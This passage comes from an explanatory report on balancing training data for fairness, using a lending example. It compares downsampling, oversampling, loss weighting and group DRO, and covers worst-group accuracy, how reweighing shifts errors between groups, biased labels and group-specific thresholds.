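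Under Article 4a, an organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective, and it must record why. A lender that wants to balance by ethnicity would therefore benefit from testing class balancing first and keeping the results. The lender must also restrict access to the ethnicity labels, must not share them, and must delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting them could make it hard to repeat the balancing when the model needs retraining on new applicants.

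Article 4a states that the extended permission creates no duty for these additional organisations to look for bias or correct it. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty under Article 10 of the Act.

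## Downsampling, oversampling or weighting the loss

A lender that has chosen its weights can apply them by downsampling, oversampling or loss weighting. The choice would make no difference with unlimited data, but it can matter a great deal on real data. Class oversampling gave a worst-group accuracy 16 points higher than class downsampling on the online comments from the previous section.

### The three procedures step by step

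The lender has to split its records at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final measurement before it does any balancing. If it copied the records of group B's repayers first, copies of the same record would end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model could score well by memorizing them.

The validation and test sets keep their original proportions, because the lender can measure accuracy separately in each cell even when the cells differ in size. The smallest cell still needs enough people for a reliable estimate. With 100 of group B's repayers in the validation set and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a three-point difference between two settings is weak evidence that one is better.

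Next, the lender counts the cells in the training set alone and computes the weights from those counts. Assume from here on that the 10,000 applicants are the training set and that the lender has set others aside. For joint balancing, the smallest cell is group B's 400 repayers. The lender then does one of the following:

- Downsampling: draw 400 applicants at random from every cell, without replacement, and train on those 1,600 in the ordinary way. Idrissi and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues both drew the subset once and kept it fixed throughout training.
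- Oversampling: fill each place in a training batch by picking one of the four cells with equal probability and then a random applicant from that cell, who stays available for later draws.
- Loss weighting: draw batches in the ordinary way, but multiply each applicant's loss by the weight of their cell.

Loss weights also need to be scaled so that they average 1 across the training examples. A common shortcut gives the largest cell a weight of 1 and every other cell the ratio of the largest cell's size to its own. For the lender, the weights are then 1 for group A's defaulters, 1.5 for its repayers, 3 for group B's defaulters and 12 for its repayers. These ratios are right, but the average weight is 1.92, so the total loss nearly doubles. Any penalty on large parameters then counts about half as much as intended, and each step in plain gradient descent becomes nearly twice as long. Dividing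 each weight by 1.92 gives the joint weights from the previous section.

Finally, the lender trains the model with several settings and measures every cell's accuracy on the validation set after each epoch (one pass through the training data). It keeps the version whose least accurate cell has the highest accuracy, and uses the test set only once, at the end.

### The same objective on average, but not the same sample

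For any fixed model, all three procedures have the same expected loss. Under loss weighting, each cell's size cancels out:

Σ (n_c / n) × [n / (4 n_c)] × L_c = (1/4) Σ L_c

Under oversampling, a quarter of the draws come from each cell, which gives the same sum. Under downsampling, a random 400 members of a cell have, on average, the same mean loss as the whole cell. With unlimited data, downsampling and loss weighting therefore lead to the same best model, which Stromberg and colleagues proved for any loss function and any number of classes and groups.

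With limited data, the procedures differ in how much they depend on chance. Suppose that losses vary about equally in every cell. A weighted average is then as precise as an ordinary average over this many examples:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For joint balancing, the lender's weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 22,790, so the effective sample size is about 4,390. Downsampling leaves 1,600 applicants, so its estimate of the balanced loss has a standard error about 1.7 times as large as the estimate from weighting.

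More than two thirds of the 22,790 comes from the 400 repayers in group B, and their small number limits what any procedure can achieve. Even with unlimited records for the other three cells, the effective sample size could not exceed 6,400. Loss weighting and downsampling both use all 400 of these repayers, so the extra precision of loss weighting comes entirely from the other cells. Balancing only the classes reduces the sample much less, leaving an effective sample size of about 9,200 under loss weighting and 7,200 applicants after downsampling.

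Oversampling and loss weighting use the same applicants but produce different batches. With loss weighting, about 27% of batches of 32 contain no repayer from group B, and the loss for each one who does appear is multiplied by 6.25. With oversampling, a batch contains eight of them on average, so the training steps are more even, although the same few people appear repeatedly.

Early in training, oversampling also leaves out part of the larger cells. One epoch of 10,000 draws would include only about 1,950 of group A's 4,800 defaulters. Idrissi and colleagues point out that oversampling therefore resembles downsampling if training stops early, since the model has seen every member of the smallest cell but only a sample of the largest.

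Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out what limited data does to a linear classifier. They had in mind retraining a network's last layer, which is itself a linear classifier. In their model, the features of two classes follow bell curves that differ only in their centres. Let π be the share of the rare class, r = (1 − π) / π the ratio of the class sizes, and δ the number of features per training example. With squared loss, the weight on the rare class that makes both classes' errors equal is

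r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

The usual weight is r alone, which is correct only when data are plentiful and δ is close to zero. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, r is 4 but the best weight is 7. When δ reaches 2π, no weight makes the errors equal.

Downsampling makes the shortage worse because it raises the number of features per example from δ to δ/(2π), here from 0.2 to 0.5. With the class centres four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class for the best weight and 9.1% for downsampling.

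The three authors then retrained the last layer of image classifiers on small samples. With 20 celebrity portraits, about a fifth of which showed straight hair, their formula gave a weight of 5.3, compared with 3.8 from the class ratio, and the larger weight led to much lower error in the worse class. The class ratio was not the best choice with 1,000 portraits either, which they attributed to a small difference between the retraining and test data or to poor generalisation. To apply the formula, they also had to estimate how many of the network's features mattered, and their estimate for the portraits was only three. The formula gives developers a reason to try weights above the class ratio, but they still have to choose one using validation data.

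### Why weights fade in networks that fit everything

Loss weighting helps only when the model cannot fit every training example. If some applicants with identical records repay and others default, the model must misclassify one group or the other, and the weights determine which. A large neural network can often fit every example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to trade off.

The loss itself shows what happens next. Let m be the log-odds that the model gives to an example's true class. Once m is large, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), so a weight w changes the loss to

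w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 12 thus has the same effect as lowering the example's log-odds by log 12, or about 2.5. Early in training, when log-odds are around 1, that is a large change. But a network that classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss further by making its parameters larger, so log-odds keep growing, and once they reach 50, a difference of 2.5 hardly matters. Earlier researchers had proved that in linear models the boundary settles in the position that leaves the widest margin to the nearest examples of each class, whatever their weights.

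Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same happens in realistic networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the predictions at first, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect on the share of images the network labelled as dogs. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. The figure was 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point, so the weights made no more difference than the starting point did.

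When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and raised its weight to compensate, the network still favoured the larger class. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of the weights, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, partly restored the effect of weighting because it stops log-odds from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it, because dropout does not discourage large parameters. Byrd and Lipton saw a practical problem in this, because a weight of 12 has different effects under different penalty strengths, so a developer has to tune the two together. Weighting also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs in their networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, but they could not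 identify why.

They repeated the test with BERT, a 2018 language model, training it to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights also faded, but for the most extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs. Developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so loss weighting can still work in a short training run, even when the model is large enough that the effect would eventually fade.

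Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of this fading.

### What large networks memorise

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020) showed how the fading affects the worst cell. They trained networks of increasing width on the hair-colour data (CelebA) with joint loss weighting. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its training examples in the worst cell and had a worst-cell test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-cell test errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

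Joint downsampling, which kept only 3.4% of the portraits (about 5,500 of 163,000), reversed the pattern. Larger networks did better both in the worst cell and on average. A large network trained this way had a worst-cell error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small weighted network had almost the same average error, 11.3%, but a worst-cell error of 25.6%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a network has to memorise. The Waterbirds dataset contains 4,795 training images, of which 240 show a bird against the "wrong" background. A network that classifies by background has to memorise those 240. If classifying by the bird itself were harder and left 10% of all images wrong, a network that did so would have to memorise about 480. Training tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters, which is usually the one with less to memorise, so it favours the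 background.

Joint downsampling leaves 224 images, 56 in each cell. A model that judged by background would now have to memorise 112 of them, but one that judged by the bird would have to memorise only about 22, so the tendency to memorise as few images as possible now favours the bird. Loss weighting cannot produce this reversal because it doesn't change the number of exceptions. In simulations, increasing model size hurt performance on the worst cell only when the majority was large enough and the misleading feature was more informative than the correct one. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

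A second explanation concerns extreme examples. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents software for testing classifiers on data from changing sources, summarises a 2023 analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues. They showed that the tails of the distributions play an important part in worst-group accuracy when a classifier leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. A larger class has more members far from its centre. If a feature follows a bell curve, the most extreme of 4,800 examples typically lies about 3.6 standard deviations out, and the most extreme of 400 about 2.9. A boundary halfway between the two extremes would sit about a third of a standard deviation too close to the smaller class. Discarding examples from the larger class until the two are the same size removes this shift, but weighting does not, because it leaves the extreme examples where they are.

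### Recent theory on when weights help

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analysed a linear classifier with many more features than examples. In their model, ordinary training fails on rare classes because noise from the many examples of the common classes dominates what the classifier learns about the rare ones. Reweighting and oversampling leave the final classifier almost unchanged. They studied adjustments that do change it. Logit adjustment trains the model in the ordinary way and then subtracts from each class's score

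τ × log N

where N is the number of training examples in the class and τ is a setting to tune. For the lender, τ = 1 would raise every applicant's log-odds of repaying by log(6,400 / 3,600), the same shift that class balancing produces in large samples. Building the correction into the training loss does not help in the long run, since the effect fades just as weights do.

Margin adjustment instead requires a wider margin around the rare class, and this requirement still has an effect after long training. Logit adjustment did best when all classes were equally easy to recognise or when the common classes were easier, while margin adjustment could do better in other cases. Mor and Carmon studied classes, not groups, so their results do not show which method would narrow a gap between groups.

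Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examine the start of training, when loss weights still have an effect. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without loss weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and to separate common from rare by step 150, but began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. With loss weights, it improved on all four digits together and had learned them by about step 70.

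They explain the delay with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how much of the data shows it. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones, or 3.2 times as long when R = 10. Weights proportional to 1/√N reduce that factor to 1.13, and it stays below 1.42 however uneven the classes are. Weighted and ordinary training still reach the same final state in the model, which agrees with the earlier experiments. The analysis covers only progress on the training data and uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy.

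Without weights, stopping early can be the wrong choice. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) proved that when a group is small and varies little, the best parameters for the whole dataset lie very close to the best parameters for the majority alone. Training can then appear almost finished while the model still ignores the minority. They trained an image network on the majority alone, then continued on all the data, about 3% of which came from the minority. Moving from the majority's solution to the one for the whole dataset took 469 epochs on average, although the parameters changed by only 0.6%. A developer who stops early therefore needs weights or balanced batches, but cannot rely on them when training for a long time.

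### Results with careful tuning

Idrissi and colleagues compared the procedures on the four datasets described earlier. They classified hair colour and birds with an image network already trained on general photographs, and sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and comments (CivilComments) with BERT. They ran each method five times at each of 50 settings, and chose the setting and epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

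Their comparison includes group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which changes the cell weights during training. Its goal is to make the largest cell loss as small as possible:

minimise over models: max over cells c of L_c

Group DRO starts with equal weights q_c that sum to 1. After each batch, it multiplies every cell's weight by e^(η × L_c), where L_c is the cell's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model to reduce Σ q_c × L_c. Joint balancing always gives each of the lender's four cells a quarter of the weight. Group DRO would give group B's repayers more than a quarter while the model fits them badly, and less once it fits them well.

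The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class downsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class oversampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Joint oversampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Joint downsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
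| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

With tuning, joint oversampling and joint downsampling came within two points of each other on every dataset. Sagawa and colleagues had found a much larger gap in large networks. Careful tuning avoided it mainly by limiting how far the models could fit the data. On hair colour, the five best settings for joint oversampling stopped after about 6 of 60 epochs on average, and those for joint downsampling after 27.

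Small differences in the hair-colour column mean little because the test set contains only 180 blond men. An accuracy of 85% on this group has a standard error of 2.7 points from the choice of test images alone.

Group DRO's average is higher because of the sentence pairs, where it scored 8.4 points above the next method. On the comments, it scored slightly below both kinds of joint balancing. The misleading clue in the sentence pairs is a negation word such as "never", which tends to accompany contradictions. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one, so a model has to learn much more than this clue to do well. Joint downsampling cuts every cell to 1,521 pairs, the size of the smallest, which leaves 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing a minor clue in this way does more harm than good, and that oversampling does similar harm if training stops early. Group DRO can correct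 for the clue without weighting all six cells equally.

They also repeated the selection under two less favorable conditions. In one, they chose settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels might. In the other, they considered only models trained with a weak penalty on large parameters and no early stopping. The entries are worst-group accuracies averaged over the four datasets.

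| Method | Full tuning | No group labels for validation | Weak penalty, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Class downsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 |
| Class oversampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Joint oversampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Joint downsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Joint oversampling without group labels for validation did 15 points worse than class oversampling with them, so a developer who can label only some of the data should label the validation set first. When nothing limited the fit, joint downsampling lost 1.5 points and joint oversampling lost 12, as the theory of fading weights predicts. Joint downsampling was also faster, taking about 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for joint oversampling and 39 for group DRO.

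### Results from long training

LaBonte and colleagues trained models without this tuning, using fixed, standard settings and no early stopping. They trained until the model had nearly fitted the data, which for hair colour took about three times as many steps as usual. They balanced only the classes, as a developer without group labels would.

On the hair-colour and comment datasets, worst-group accuracy with either class oversampling or loss weighting fell as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the smaller group within the rare class. In the hair-colour data, non-blonds outnumber blonds by 5.71 to 1, so oversampling draws each of the 1,387 blond men 5.71 times as often as each non-blond person. After enough epochs, the network can memorise these men individually without learning to recognise blond men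 in general.

Class downsampling avoided the collapse on hair colour. It kept every blond man and raised their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on the bird data, for the reason given in the previous section. It cut the number of landbirds over water from 184 to about 56, and their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two procedures. Their mixture method first discards part of the larger class, for example until it is three times the size of the smaller one, and then oversamples the smaller class to balance the batches. The best mixture reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on birds and 77.6% on comments, better than any single procedure. On birds, though, it beat class oversampling by only 1.2 points, and on hair colour plain class downsampling was still best, at 74.1%.

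The lender could try the same idea with cells, though LaBonte and colleagues tested it only on classes. The lender would reduce every cell to at most 1,200 applicants, leaving 4,000 in total, and then draw equally from all four cells. The largest weight would be three times the smallest instead of twelve times, and the effective sample size would be 3,200, compared with 4,390 for weighting everyone and 1,600 for full downsampling.

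These results contradict the advice of Idrissi and colleagues, who recommended class oversampling over class downsampling, and on hair colour the ranking of the two methods reversed. Much of the disagreement comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to find settings and stopping points at which oversampling still worked, and their training curves show its performance peaking early and then declining. LaBonte and colleagues also note that well-chosen early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. The two teams used different image networks, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

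Class downsampling's result on the comments is hard to explain. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the method can work well unless the larger class contains a small cell. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity make up a third of that dataset, so class downsampling should have been safe. But Idrissi and colleagues found that it did ten points worse than ordinary training, even after tuning. They suggest that a random draw can easily leave out the few examples in the worst cell. That could explain the result on birds but not the one on comments, where the two smallest cells are both toxic and class downsampling keeps every toxic comment.

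The teams also differ on how much a developer can do without group labels for validation. Idrissi and colleagues replaced worst-group accuracy with average accuracy, which depends little on the rare class. LaBonte and colleagues used the accuracy of the worst class, which needs no group labels, and on all three datasets this led them to the same procedure or mixture as worst-group accuracy did. This was an easier test, because they were choosing among a few balancing methods rather than among 50 settings and many stopping points. Still, worst-class accuracy is a better substitute than average accuracy when group labels are missing.

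LaBonte and colleagues also trained models of 3 million to about 100 million parameters and found that larger ones usually had better worst-group accuracy, provided that the balancing procedure suited the dataset. The earlier finding that wider networks did worse in the smallest cells, which seems to conflict with this, came from weighted training, which loses its effect in large networks. LaBonte and colleagues instead used the best procedure for each dataset, and their models were pretrained on large general datasets. The largest gains, of up to 40 points, came where the model never fitted all of its training data, as with BERT on the sentence pairs. A developer therefore cannot tell from the number of parameters alone whether weighting will lose its effect.

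### Choosing a procedure

Training accuracy in each cell is a better guide. If it stays well below 100%, as it will for a lender with a simple model and a few recorded facts per applicant, loss weighting is the natural choice because it uses all 10,000 applicants. If it approaches 100%, the lender can check whether the weights still affect the model by training two weighted models from different random starting points and one model without weights. If the unweighted model's predictions differ from those of the weighted models no more than the weighted models' predictions differ from each other, the weights no longer have an effect. The lender can then stop training earlier, strengthen the penalty on large parameters, or downsample.

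For a network that can fit all its training data, joint downsampling is a good first method to try when group labels are available. It is fast and depends least on when training stops. The smallest cell has no fixed minimum size: 56 images per cell gave the best result of any method on birds, because the network had been pretrained on other photographs, but 1,521 examples per cell were too few for sentence pairs. Where downsampling would discard nearly all the data and the task is hard, group DRO or a mixture is worth trying. The lender should also repeat the random draw several times, since a single subset of 1,600 applicants may be unusual.

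Without group labels for training, the lender has to consider which class might contain a small cell. If the cell may be in the larger class, class downsampling risks removing most of it, and class oversampling with early stopping is safer. If the cell is in the rare class, class downsampling protects it, while long training with oversampling makes the model more likely to memorise its members. A lender that doesn't know which class contains the cell can compare both procedures and a mixture by worst-class accuracy, and spend any labelling budget on the validation set. All of these procedures also distort the predicted probabilities, so a lender that uses them to set interest rates has to correct them first.

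## What balancing does to accuracy and to each group's errors

Balancing often lowers a model's overall accuracy on people like those in the original records. It can also leave overall accuracy unchanged while moving errors from one group to another, which a developer can detect only by counting each group's errors separately.

### Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy

Let TPR be the true positive rate, TNR the true negative rate (the share of actual negatives that the classifier rejects) and π the base rate. Then

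accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, whatever their size:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Here is a made-up classifier for the lender's 10,000 applicants, of whom 36% repay:

| | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 0.70 | 0.90 | 82.8% | 80% |
| After balancing | 0.82 | 0.80 | 80.7% | 81% |

After balancing, 432 more repayers get a loan, but so do 640 more defaulters. The model makes 208 more mistakes, so accuracy falls. Balanced accuracy rises because each repayer has 6,400 / 3,600 = 1.78 times the weight of a defaulter, so the 432 extra loans to repayers count as 768, which is more than 640.

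Balanced accuracy improves whenever the true positive rate gains more than the true negative rate loses. Accuracy improves only if the gain is more than (1 − π) / π times the loss. Here the gain is 1.2 times the loss and accuracy requires 1.78, so balanced accuracy improves but accuracy falls. With a base rate of 1%, the gain would have to be more than 99 times the loss.

Neither measure is enough to decide which model is better, because each has a built-in weighting of the two kinds of mistake. If a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, the balanced model is much worse for the lender. A hospital looking for a treatable cancer might accept 640 false alarms to find 432 more cases.

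In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid balanced the Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict from US census records whether a person has a high income. They added synthetic people, interpolated between real ones, until all four combinations of race and income were equally common. With logistic regression, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% and balanced accuracy rose from 68% to 76%. The true positive rate of the disadvantaged racial group went from 13 points below the other group's to 2 points above it.

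The five-point loss of accuracy came from correcting for the rare class, not from narrowing that gap. When the three researchers instead resampled the cells to Kamiran–Calders proportions, which keep the overall base rate, the true positive rates also came within 2 points of each other, while accuracy stayed at 82% and balanced accuracy at 68%.

The same results show that how much balancing appears to improve fairness can depend heavily on the measure. Making the cells equal barely changed the difference in positive prediction rates between the racial groups, which went from 9 points to 8, but the ratio of the two rates rose from 0.41 to 0.79. These figures imply positive rates of roughly 6% and 15% before balancing, and 30% and 38% after. The ratio looked better because the model predicted a high income far more often for both groups.

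### How reweighing can move errors onto a small group

Ionescu and colleagues used simulated patients to find out which group Kamiran–Calders reweighing harms. "Positive" here means having a medical condition, so the false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the model misses. The base rate was always 10% in group B and was 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population, which gives six scenarios.

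They repeated the simulation 3,000 times, each time generating 10,000 people per condition, training on 7,000 and testing on the other 3,000. They trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights: logistic regression with and without a penalty on large coefficients, a decision tree, two methods that combine many trees (a random forest and gradient boosting), and a small neural network.

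The weights did the most harm when group A was a minority with the higher base rate. With unpenalised logistic regression, group A's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, with 74% of that narrowing coming from the increase in group A's rate and the rest from better detection in group B.

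The table shows what happened to the group with the higher base rate in each condition where the rates differed.

| Share of population | Base rate (other group's) | Change in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% (10%) | +6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% (10%) | +3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% (7%) | +5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% (7%) | +2.0 points | 20 |

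Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition. The first row shows how changes in the two groups can nearly cancel out. In a population of 10,000, the 2,000 people in group A would have about 16 more missed cases, and the 8,000 in group B would have about 17 fewer. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between the groups would conclude that fairness had improved with no downside.

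The same method, reweighing, greatly helped a minority with the lower base rate. When group A made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 7%, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, or about 78 fewer missed cases per 10,000 members. The majority's rate rose by 2.0 points, and the gap between the groups shrank from 15.8 points to 2.6. Only 15% of that change came from the majority doing worse. When the base rates were equal, reweighing changed neither group's rate by more than 0.1 points.

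As with the lender, the smaller group's log-odds change most because the larger group has more influence on the overall base rate. If 20% of people have a base rate of 13.5% and the rest have 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%, much closer to the majority's. The higher-rate group's log-odds fell by 0.26 when it was the minority, by 0.16 to 0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and by 0.07 when it was the majority.

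How much a group's error rate changes also depends on how many of its members score near the threshold. The second and third rows of the table have groups of equal size and the same difference in log-odds, but the false negative rate rose more in the third. More of that group's positives scored close to the threshold, so a similar shift pushed more of them below it.

The pattern held for the other classifiers, though the effects were smaller for those based on trees. The false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points for a minority with the higher base rate, and by 1.4 to 2.3 points for a majority with the higher base rate. With the decision tree, the false negative rate of the minority with the higher base rate differed from the majority's by only 0.3 points at first, but reweighing left it 4.3 points higher.

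These numbers come from synthetic data with accurate labels, so they are not estimates for any real hospital. The model took the group as an input, and no other feature was related to group membership. Every decision used a threshold of 0.5. Ionescu and colleagues did not compare reweighing with other remedies.

Some of the same researchers had seen a similar pattern in real patients. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (2024), Wong, Saini and colleagues predicted which of 19,430 women would screen positive for depression after giving birth. Women from racial and ethnic minorities screened positive more often than non-Hispanic White women, and models without reweighing had a false negative rate 18.4 percentage points lower for them. Kamiran–Calders weights reduced the difference to 1.8 points, partly by giving more weight to White women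 who screened positive. Wong and colleagues warn that narrowing the gap may bring back bias against minority patients, whose depression is already more likely to go undiagnosed.

### Parity that leaves people worse off

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises fairness methods for "levelling down", or reaching equality by making people worse off, in the most extreme cases without benefiting anyone. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed gaps by worsening performance for every group, most of all for the group that had done best.

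Whether both groups can lose depends partly on whether the model can use group membership. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) studies the most accurate classifier that satisfies a given limit on unfairness, so small samples and the choice of training method don't affect its results. If the classifier can use group membership, the limit moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions, so the group with the lower rate of positive decisions never loses and the group with the higher rate never gains.

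If the classifier cannot use group membership, both groups' rates can move in the same direction. Suppose a lender approves only one type of applicant, which makes up 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Refusing half of these applicants at random would cut the gap from 30 points to 15 but hurt both groups. Approving half of all the other applicants would also cut it to 15 and would benefit both groups. If the approved type only just passes the threshold and everyone else is far below it, refusing people causes fewer errors, so the most accurate way to narrow the gap is to approve fewer people in both groups.

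Yang, Chang and Chen call the group with more positive decisions "advantaged", a term that suits loan decisions better than disease prediction. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, the minority with the higher base rate received more positive predictions because a larger share of its members were ill. Calling that group advantaged would make its extra missed cases sound like a lost privilege.

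### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The case against reweighing weakens if the labels are biased. Suppose group B's true base rate is 40%, the same as group A's, but the lender's records wrongly list half of group B's 800 repayers as defaulters. The records then show 400 repayers among 2,000 people, or 20%, as in the lender's table.

A perfect classifier would approve all 800 qualified people in group B. Measured against the records, it would appear to make 400 mistakes and be 80% accurate. A classifier that refused everyone in group B would have the same measured accuracy, although its true accuracy is only 60%. With slightly more mislabelling, refusing everyone in group B would score higher than approving the qualified people. Measured accuracy can therefore fall after balancing even when decisions have improved.

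Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when reweighting can undo this kind of damage. They assumed that data are unlimited, that group A's data are sound, that both groups have the same true base rate, and that the best classifier for each group makes mistakes at random and at the same rate.

The first kind of bias is that some of group B's positives never enter the records. If each positive has a probability β of being included, weighting the recorded ones by 1/β restores the right balance. For example, if half of the group's repayers are missing, each recorded repayer counts twice.

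The second kind is the mislabelling described above. If p is group A's base rate and ν is the probability that a positive in group B appears as a negative, each recorded positive in group B needs a weight of

Z = [1 − p(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − p)]

For the lender, p is 0.4 and ν is 0.5, so Z is 2.67. Among group B's true repayers, the 400 with correct labels now have a total weight of about 1,067, compared with 400 for those with wrong labels, so the model learns to approve true repayers. No true defaulters are recorded as repayers, so none of them gain weight and the model still refuses them. Blum and Stangl proved that this weight leads to the best classifier for any ν below 1.

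Kamiran–Calders weights would also give the right decisions for group B here, but they would lower group A's scores even though group A's labels were correct.

Reweighting can fail when a group has both missing records and wrong labels, because the groups' recorded base rates can match even though the labels are wrong. Suppose group B has 300 true positives and 900 true negatives, a base rate of 25%, and group A has the same base rate. Two thirds of group B's negatives never enter the records, which leaves 300, and half of its positives are recorded as negatives. The records now show 150 positives among 600 people, which is still 25%, so reweighting to match the base rates changes nothing. But half of the 300 people in group B who should receive a positive decision are labelled negative, and any further mislabelling would lead the model to reject all 300.

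Blum and Stangl showed that an equal opportunity constraint can work in this situation. The developer chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased records from those with equal true positive rates in the two groups. Mislabelling or losing positives at random does not change the best classifier's true positive rate, so that classifier still satisfies the constraint. Rejecting everyone in group B would require rejecting everyone in group A, which causes too many errors. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the constraint leads to that classifier however strong either bias is, as long as some positives are still recorded correctly.

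Equalized odds does not work when positives are mislabelled as negatives. The best classifier approves people whom the records wrongly list as defaulters, and these approvals are counted as false positives. The classifier therefore appears to have a higher false positive rate in group B, so equalized odds rules it out.

This defence's weak point is that it assumes equal true base rates, when group B may really repay less often. Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere, but point to alleged crimes for which groups have similar offence rates but very different arrest rates. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended their equal opportunity result to any data distribution, under simple conditions on the amount of bias and provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust to begin with.

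Even a few biased labels can have a large effect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. Changing labels harmed fairness considerably more, mainly by lowering the group's true positive rate.

Training records alone cannot show whether a difference in base rates is real, but a better measurement of the outcome sometimes can. For example, *Preparing for the bedside* describes a postpartum depression model whose developers noted that the rates recorded at their hospital probably reflected who received treatment, not who was ill. Earlier models trained on diagnoses and prescriptions had predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women. Wong and colleagues instead used questionnaire results from a hospital that screens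 all patients after a live birth, and found higher rates among minority women.

Kamiran–Calders reweighing lowers minority women's scores when the labels are questionnaire results, but would raise them if the labels were diagnoses. Questionnaires can also miss cases, since some studies have found that low-income Black women report milder symptoms than White women with equivalent diagnoses.

### Group-specific thresholds as an alternative

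A developer who wants to equalise error rates can do so directly, by training the most accurate model available and then choosing a separate threshold for each group. For equal opportunity, the developer chooses thresholds that give both groups the same true positive rate on held-out data.

Separate thresholds can help one group without changing decisions for the other. In the earlier example with three scores, lowering only group B's threshold to 0.4 would lead to the same decisions as Kamiran–Calders reweighing and change nothing for group A. In group B, 200 more repayers would get loans, but so would 300 more defaulters. A hospital could likewise lower the threshold only for the group with more missed cases and accept more false alarms in that group.

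Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared threshold adjustment with five fairness methods that change the data or the training. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from a US census survey. On each dataset, they adjusted the thresholds of the most accurate model. At every size of error gap between groups, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any other, within the margin of error. Earlier comparisons had often put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage by requiring it to equalise error rates exactly, while other methods only narrowed the gap.

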